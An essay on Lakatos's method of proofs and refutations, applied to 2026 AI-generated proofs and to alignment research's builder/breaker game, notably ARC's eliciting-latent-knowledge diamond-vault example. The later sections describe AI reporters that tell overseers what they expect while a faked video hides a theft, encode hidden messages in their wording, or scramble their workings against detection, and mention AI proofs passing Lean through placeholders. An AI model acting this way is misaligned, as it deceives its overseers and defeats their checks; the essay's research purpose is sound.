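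This entropy measures how much information a system can produce per step. In the 1950s mathematicians suspected that two systems could match on a standard test, spectral isomorphism, without being equivalent. An endless series of coin tosses and an endless series of die rolls match on this test. Equivalent systems must have the same entropy, but a fair coin produces 1 bit per toss and a fair six-sided die about 2.58 bits per roll, so they are not equivalent. Andrei Kolmogorov used this kind of argument, which needed the concept of entropy, in 1958. Werndl finds that entropy is justified both by its role in this argument and because it captures an idea of information that people already had.

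She identifies other good reasons for adopting a definition:

- It captures an existing idea that helps to describe the natural world. In a "weakly mixing" system, for example, any event is nearly independent of almost all events far enough in the past.
- It turns out to be equivalent to a condition that mathematicians already cared about. Eberhard Hopf arrived at weak mixing in 1932 by asking what a system must be like if two copies of it, taken together, are to be *ergodic*, meaning that they do not split into separate parts that never exchange states.
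- It removes a redundant condition from an accepted definition.

Werndl also finds such reasons in the fields Lakatos took his examples from. For example, many textbooks define the radius of convergence of a power series (the distance within which it converges) by a formula, because the formula gives the same answer as an earlier definition and is easier to calculate.

It is hard to say how much of this Lakatos would have disputed, because he never stated how common he thought proof-generated concepts were, and he wrote in his thesis that his account does not cover all of mathematics. Werndl's detailed evidence comes mainly from one field, and her claim that nearly every modern subject has several kinds of justification rests on her general knowledge of mathematics. But one field is enough to refute the strong reading, that progress always replaces ordinary concepts with proof-generated ones.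 Werndl agrees with Lakatos that looking at the proof is a better response to counterexamples than monster-barring, exception-barring or monster-adjustment.

Alison Pease and her colleagues asked a narrower question, whether Lakatos's methods are precise enough for a computer to follow. In *The TM System for Repairing Non-Theorems* (2005), Simon Colton and Pease described a program that takes a false statement and generates examples that satisfy it and others that violate it. It then looks for a concept that separates the two kinds and tries to prove the statement for only the first. Given the false claim that in every group (a set with an operation resembling addition or multiplication) the order of combination makes no difference, it can prove the claim for groups in which every element is its own inverse. The program found meaningful repairs for 81 of 98 false statements. Like Beta, it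 works from examples and not from a failed proof, so its success is evidence for exception-barring more than for lemma-incorporation.

*Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) describes how Pease and colleagues (2017) turned Lakatos's methods into a dialogue game, with rules for how speakers may reply to one another, and implemented the whole game in software. The model shows that the methods can be written as exact rules, but not how often mathematicians follow them. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) adds that proofs may begin in a shared inquiry like the one in the classroom in Lakatos's book, but that mathematicians perhaps most often present them to teach.

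Despite these objections, philosophers credit the book with starting the philosophy of mathematical practice, the study of how mathematicians work. Lakatos searched old papers to find where definitions came from, while his contemporaries mostly asked what numbers are or whether mathematics could rest on set theory. According to *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013), he extended Pólya's project by giving a rational account of a process that people had attributed to luck or intuition. Critics like Werndl use his own method to argue against him, citing other cases.

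### Can a formal proof be wrong?

Lakatos denied that anybody could be certain of having found all the hidden lemmas in a proof. Worrall and Zahar disagreed in notes they added to the 1976 edition. They argued that modern logic provides a short list of exact rules, which Cauchy lacked, for getting from one line of a proof to the next. Anyone can check such a proof in a finite number of steps, and its conclusion is true if its axioms are, so any remaining doubt is about the axioms. The editors were confident that Lakatos, who came to admire formal logic, would have changed the passage himself.

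Philip Davis and Reuben Hersh objected in *The Mathematical Experience* (1981) that formal proofs are not the proofs mathematicians write and read. Lakatos's editors had already conceded that people may go wrong when they translate ordinary mathematics into a formal system. Lakatos himself had largely made this point in *What Does a Mathematical Proof Prove?*, an essay from about 1960, where he said that a formal proof is reliable but that we can't be quite certain what it is reliable about.

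Euler's formula illustrates the difficulty. A computer can refute the formula with a hollow cube if we formalise Legendre's definition of a polyhedron, and can prove it if we formalise "convex polyhedron" instead. Both results would be correct, but we would still have to decide which definition to study. The editors were right about the steps from axioms to theorem, but Lakatos was right about the earlier step of choosing definitions.

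### The argument over machine proofs in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written as computer code, had checked the proofs in 162 of them. On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers.

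DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, respond with an argument they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979. They hold that a theorem becomes part of mathematics when people read it, criticise it, simplify it and use it, and that people have too little attention to do this for hundreds of manuscripts at once. They open with an exchange from Lakatos in which a pupil asks how we know that proof checking is always accurate. The answer is that we know nothing for certain, and that the desire for certainty leads people to raise "very boring problems".

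Their best argument is about definitions. They write that Euler's formula "was proved. Still, it was incorrect", because Euler had no way to exclude the picture frame or the hollow cube. An AI system that slightly misreads a conjecture when translating it into Lean can likewise prove the wrong statement flawlessly. This is Lakatos's point about translation, but their history is imprecise. They credit "monster-barring" with helping to produce the rigorous definition of a polyhedron, whereas in the dialogue Delta's monster-barring keeps failing until somebody looks at the proof.

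They also ask who checks the checker, a question described as boring in their opening quotation. In the summer of 2026, AI tools found bugs in Lean that let invalid proofs through, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns what happens when we repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1. An independent checker also missed the error. A checked proof can therefore be wrong because of a bug, but programmers can fix the bug and run the proof again. Fixing Lean would not show whether a definition matches what people meant.

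*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues for machine checking. The checker's developers keep its core small so that people can audit it. A proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions cannot be wrong unless the checker is. The condition about assumptions matters, because an audit of 44 AI-written proofs that Lean had compiled rejected 19 for using a placeholder that makes Lean accept a result without proof. But an auditor can find such a placeholder without understanding the mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems already looks wrong. So does their claim that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof at all, because a checked theorem is proved even if nobody has learned much from it yet.

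In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that the proof assistant Lean has verified. But he calls this an appeal to authority, since he does not know that they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every claim unless compelled to accept it. Lean mechanises the sceptic's role by checking each step. It can reject a faulty step, as the student Gamma does in Lakatos's dialogue, but it does not help decide whether a picture frame is a polyhedron.

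De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that understanding is missing. They say that mathematicians value a proof because it gives them reasons they can grasp for themselves and ideas they can pass on. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) similarly interprets DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's 1979 argument as accepting that mechanical checking works but denying that this is what makes mathematics trustworthy. Somebody still has to judge whether the checked statement expresses what mathematicians care about, and AI systems can now produce such statements faster than people can judge them.

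As a practical test, DeMillo and Lipton propose that an AI company choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can defend its definitions and answer questions from the floor. The audience would be much like Lakatos's class.

### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

Famous problems are a poor guide to what AI-found counterexamples usually look like, so Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, sampled 200 recent mathematics preprints at random and took one conjecture from each. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove or refute every conjecture, gave the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and gave those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. They also gave each later model the earlier attempts.

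| Pass | Counterexamples | Proofs | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 | 75 |
| Total | 70 | 55 | 75 |

A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each answer and accepted 84% of them. No expert or proof checker verified the answers, so these are candidate solutions. The numbers are better evidence of the kind of answer the models give than of how many problems they solved.

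A reviewing model classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. The rest were standard constructions. In the third pass, however, five of the six accepted counterexamples involved a less obvious choice.

The reviewing model also judged that a "significant portion" of the counterexamples from the first two passes exploited a badly stated conjecture. Examples include the trivial group, which has one element, and a graph with a single vertex. The solving models' answers sometimes included the remark that the conjecture was refuted "exactly as stated", and those answers often also listed changes that would rescue it. An author who replies that nobody meant the trivial group is monster-barring, but the reply may well be fair here, because the counterexample exposes a missing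 condition that the author may have had in mind all along.

Lakatos's more fruitful counterexamples were to conjectures that already had a proof. The picture frame, for example, broke a step of Cauchy's proof, and that step led to the concept of a simple polyhedron. A new conjecture usually has no proof yet, so a counterexample to it can't reveal a faulty lemma. Some of the sampled conjectures may also have had no serious attempts at proof or refutation, which would help explain why standard examples were enough to refute them.

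The proofs in the study also introduced few new concepts. Jenne and colleagues counted the definitions that the models introduced, excluding those from the original paper, other literature and standard mathematics, and found none in 47 of the 55 proofs. This measure is crude, as they acknowledge, because a proof can contain a new idea without naming it, and many good human proofs define nothing new.

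## Builder and breaker in alignment research, 2021 to 2026

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also develop ideas by looking for cases in which those ideas fail. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes a way of doing this on paper. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), alternates between thinking of a training method that might produce a well-behaved AI and trying to tell a plausible story in which the method produces one that deceives people and resists correction. He rejects a method if he finds even one such story, or if the method costs too much to compete with ordinary training.

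Christiano aims for methods that work in the worst case because nobody knows what future AI systems will learn. He thinks this may make the research easier, since it takes less time to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If the search failed, he hoped to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment is hard.

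He cites cryptography as a precedent. Early cryptographers told stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned those stories into exact definitions. One such definition is semantic security, which requires, roughly, that nobody with limited computing power can learn anything useful about a message's contents from its encrypted form.

### The diamond vault

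In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) present the method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an AI, and a breaker, who describes a case in which the proposal fails. They apply it to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including what its human overseers cannot check.

ARC's example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People can't follow the more complicated plans, so they watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. The AI may therefore choose a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and a hacked camera shows it still on its pedestal. But for the predicted video to be correct, the predictor's internal calculations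 must in some sense reflect the hack. ARC wants to add a *reporter*, which uses those calculations to answer people's questions.

The first round goes as follows.

1. The builder proposes to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault during training, so any tampering is obvious. The builder hopes that the reporter will stay honest when the plans become too complicated for people to follow.
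2. The breaker supplies a test case in which the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities), but with different ones. The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has one for where the diamond is.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce. This *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It finds the diamond among the points in space and reports whether it is in the vault.
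4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. This *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. If that succeeds, the breaker needs a new case. Otherwise the builder needs a new method.

The two reporters answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" like this:

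| Situation | Occurs in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond untouched | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Yes | No | No |
| Theft hidden by a faked video | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters get every training question right, so their training scores are equal and the breaker wins the round. If the people who write the training answers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces it.

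The builder next suggests that a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the training answers. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will now get the answer wrong in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a better observer who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter passes the new training but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

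### A round from the prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better training methods. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 proposals received honourable mentions of $1,000 each, bringing the total to $274,000. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

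Many prizewinners used the fact that a human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or has been stolen and a faked video hides the theft. Its answers therefore contain less information about the world than a direct translator's. These prizewinners proposed training a second AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and rewarding the reporter when its answers help.

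The breaker first replies that a reporter could hide information in its wording. "Yes" and "Yes, it is" mean the same to a person, but the second AI could learn to read them as 0 and 1. The reporter could then be very helpful to the second AI while telling people only what they would have believed anyway. It could also send signals by answering arbitrarily whenever people are unsure of the truth.

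Contestants limited this by stripping out differences in wording or allowing only a few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter could not make up each one separately.

The harder counterexample is a reporter that gets around both restrictions. Many complete and consistent accounts of the world fit the video, and the reporter uses its choice among them as a code. For example, it could encode information in what it says is happening on the dark side of the moon. The builder can ban irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering took place.

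ARC thought that a reporter could nearly always hide information in its wording, so it gave proposals that failed this way at most an honourable mention. The harder counterexample depends on the further pessimistic assumption that the reporter can find and encode a suitable account of the world without too much computation. ARC gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample defeated.

### How closely the game resembles Lakatos's method

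Christiano and colleagues cite Christiano's earlier post and a 2015 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, as sources for their method. Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, says the game is to some extent "just the ordinary philosophical method". Neither explanation mentions Lakatos, and there is no evidence that he influenced them, but many of the moves are similar to those Lakatos describes.

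A builder who calls a failure story implausible is doing something like monster-barring, trying to show that the case doesn't count. But redefining terms, as Delta does, isn't enough under the rules. The builder has to find an inconsistency in the scenario or show that training would produce the right reporter. Christiano found an inconsistency in one of his own stories, in which an AI predicts events by simulating the world atom by atom, and people can't connect the terms it uses with the things they care about. The simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. However, an AI with a simpler but equally unfamiliar model of the world would cause the same problem.

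ARC excludes some cases in advance. It ignores a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it outputs "banana", because ARC expects ordinary training techniques to prevent such behaviour. It also counts only clear failures. Swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly theft, but the breaker can't win with a case where the diamond's atoms are replaced one by one over many years, because it's unclear whether that is theft. This resembles Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra, although ARC justifies its choice of domain by arguing that honest answers in the clear cases may be enough for people to use AI safely.

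When all his methods look doomed, Christiano sometimes adds an assumption about the world and discards the stories that violate it. One example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with well-behaved AIs can copy whatever strategies a misbehaving AI might use to gain influence. Like lemma-incorporation, this turns a refuted claim into a conditional one. But the Teacher took his conditions from the steps of Cauchy's proof, and Christiano has no such proof. Like Beta, he may therefore exclude the known failures without learning why the method works elsewhere.

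Demski's version is closer to Lakatos. His builder must give an argument for safety and state its assumptions. The breaker can show that an assumption is implausible, or describe a case that, like Gamma's cylinder, satisfies every stated assumption and still refutes the conclusion. The builder can then give a more detailed argument or state another assumption, much as Alpha and Gamma stated the hidden lemmas. Demski also sees the game as cooperative, since both players want a safe plan and each takes responsibility for avoiding a different kind of error.

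The concept of a "human simulator" came out of a failure. People who expect any reporter with a perfect training record to be honest have no reason to distinguish honest reporters from human simulators. Similarly, Corfield points out that Lakatos's pupils needed the word "Eulerian", for polyhedra with V − E + F = 2, only after they had met polyhedra without this property. The new concept has also proved useful outside the vault example. Demski uses it to illustrate a general problem with training by feedback, which is that an AI can get good feedback either by learning what people want or by learning how they judge. But it is not yet a proof-generated concept like "simple polyhedron", because ARC has not found a property that guarantees an honest reporter.

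The main reason is that ARC had nothing like Cauchy's proof to analyse. The argument for training on easy questions was only that direct translation might be the most natural way to answer them. The human simulator undermines this hope but does not reveal a particular step to repair. Officially, the builder starts again with a new algorithm. This is closer to Gamma's surrender than to the Teacher's method. In practice, Christiano designs each new algorithm to handle the failures of earlier ones, so something survives each refutation.

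The breaker's counterexamples also describe an imaginary AI that may never exist, whereas we can count the edges of Lakatos's picture frame. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can specify a story about the world as completely as a computer scientist can specify a network on which an algorithm runs slowly. He relies on being able to add detail wherever somebody doubts the story.

Whether a breaker's story is a global or a local counterexample depends on the claim. ARC wants a method that works in every plausible case, however unlikely, just as the original conjecture was about every polyhedron. The human simulator is a global counterexample to the claim that training on easy questions meets this standard, but only a local one to the weaker claim that such training will usually work. Like Gamma's interior triangle, it refutes a step in the argument for the weaker claim, which may still be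 true because training might happen to produce a direct translator. Demski warns that readers often mistake a breaker's story for a prediction.

### Objections from Shah and Turner

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, supported Christiano's method but asked how he decides a failure story is good enough. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows it isn't. Shah then pointed out that one story seems to defeat every algorithm. Designers can't fully control what a network learns, so the network may have learned a rule that works in every situation they considered and fails disastrously in another.

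Christiano replied that this is where he starts. He then asks what the rule is, what the new situation is and why the combination leads to disaster. Sometimes the details contradict one another, and he drops the story. He can't fill in every detail, so he eventually has to judge that the story is plausible enough. Shah accepted this but doubted that he could make the same judgements. Lakatos's dialogue has a similar problem with Kappa, who could refute anything by stretching words. Christiano's demand for detail keeps the breaker from winning too easily, but it won't settle a dispute between two researchers who find different stories plausible.

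In a comment on Demski's post, Alex Turner objected that researchers playing the game keep designing around speculative dangers until they are exploring only a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example was an AI that first learns by predicting and imitating data and then receives rewards for approaching a diamond. A breaker may object that the AI could learn to care about the reward process instead of diamonds. Turner conjectured that at the start of the second stage the AI would not have a detailed model of its own training, so the rewards might strengthen a concept of diamonds first. He thought researchers should investigate when this happens, but often conclude at once that simple reward training can't work.

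Demski answered that the builder is free to make this argument. He compared the game to a search in which a counterexample makes one branch look less promising but doesn't close it. The builder's next move, he said, can be an experiment. Turner agreed that this would be productive and said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it. They still disagreed about the evidence. Demski doubted that experiments on current systems would reveal much about far more capable ones.

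Demski's answer works for his own version of the game, in which builders may argue that a failure is improbable. It works less well for ARC's version, because the ELK report requires a training method to succeed in the breaker's test case "regardless of how likely that is". An experiment showing that the case is rare would not be enough. Turner's complaint resembles Omega's worry that lemma-incorporation narrows a theorem until it covers too little.

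In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), the researcher who writes as TsviBT suggests that newcomers play the game five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. TsviBT advises starting with complete plans for safe AI, because someone who studies only one component may not notice that the difficulty has moved to another.

### ARC's agenda in 2026

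ARC has since moved towards problems it can state mathematically. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it adopted the goal of understanding a neural network's outputs better than random sampling allows. Sampling means running the network on many inputs and assuming that it behaves similarly on the rest. This is risky because the network may behave well on every input tested but disastrously on a rare untested one.

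ARC wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Michael Winer, an ARC researcher giving his own view, explains the idea in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" method performs at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

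Winer illustrates the rule with a problem about whole numbers. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. We want the average of λ(i) over all i from 1 to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. Suppose we check 100 numbers and find 60 values of +1 and 40 of −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 20/100 = 0.2. A mechanistic method might instead start from the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing one value doesn't help predict another. The unchecked numbers then contribute zero to the estimated sum, and the estimated average is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

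This estimate could be badly wrong if the presumption is false. ARC provisionally believes that any such failure has a structural reason that someone could state and feed back into the method as "advice". Lambda likewise took the cylinder as a sign of a hidden lemma. Winer admits that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such a repair.

The principle has had some success with simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that beats sampling, in theory and in experiments, on wide multilayer perceptrons (a basic type of neural network) with random weights. The method tracks statistics of the inputs through the network, layer by layer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also launched a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for these networks. Contestants work on a definite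 numerical problem, whereas ARC judged the 2022 entries by looking for stories in which they failed. Random networks are much easier to handle than trained ones, though, because training adds structure that the method would have to take into account.

One difficulty from the 2022 contest remains. Some contestants proposed detecting a human simulator by its resemblance to other models that predict human behaviour. ARC replied that the simulator's workings could be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could recognise them. Winer accepts that, in the worst case, scrambled weights could also make it hopeless to analyse a finished network. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it forms.

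Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the agenda closest to the diamond vault. It would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reasons, such as a video that shows the diamond only because somebody has hacked the camera. Winer writes that nobody has turned this hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that he can't explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it studies why trained networks perform well.
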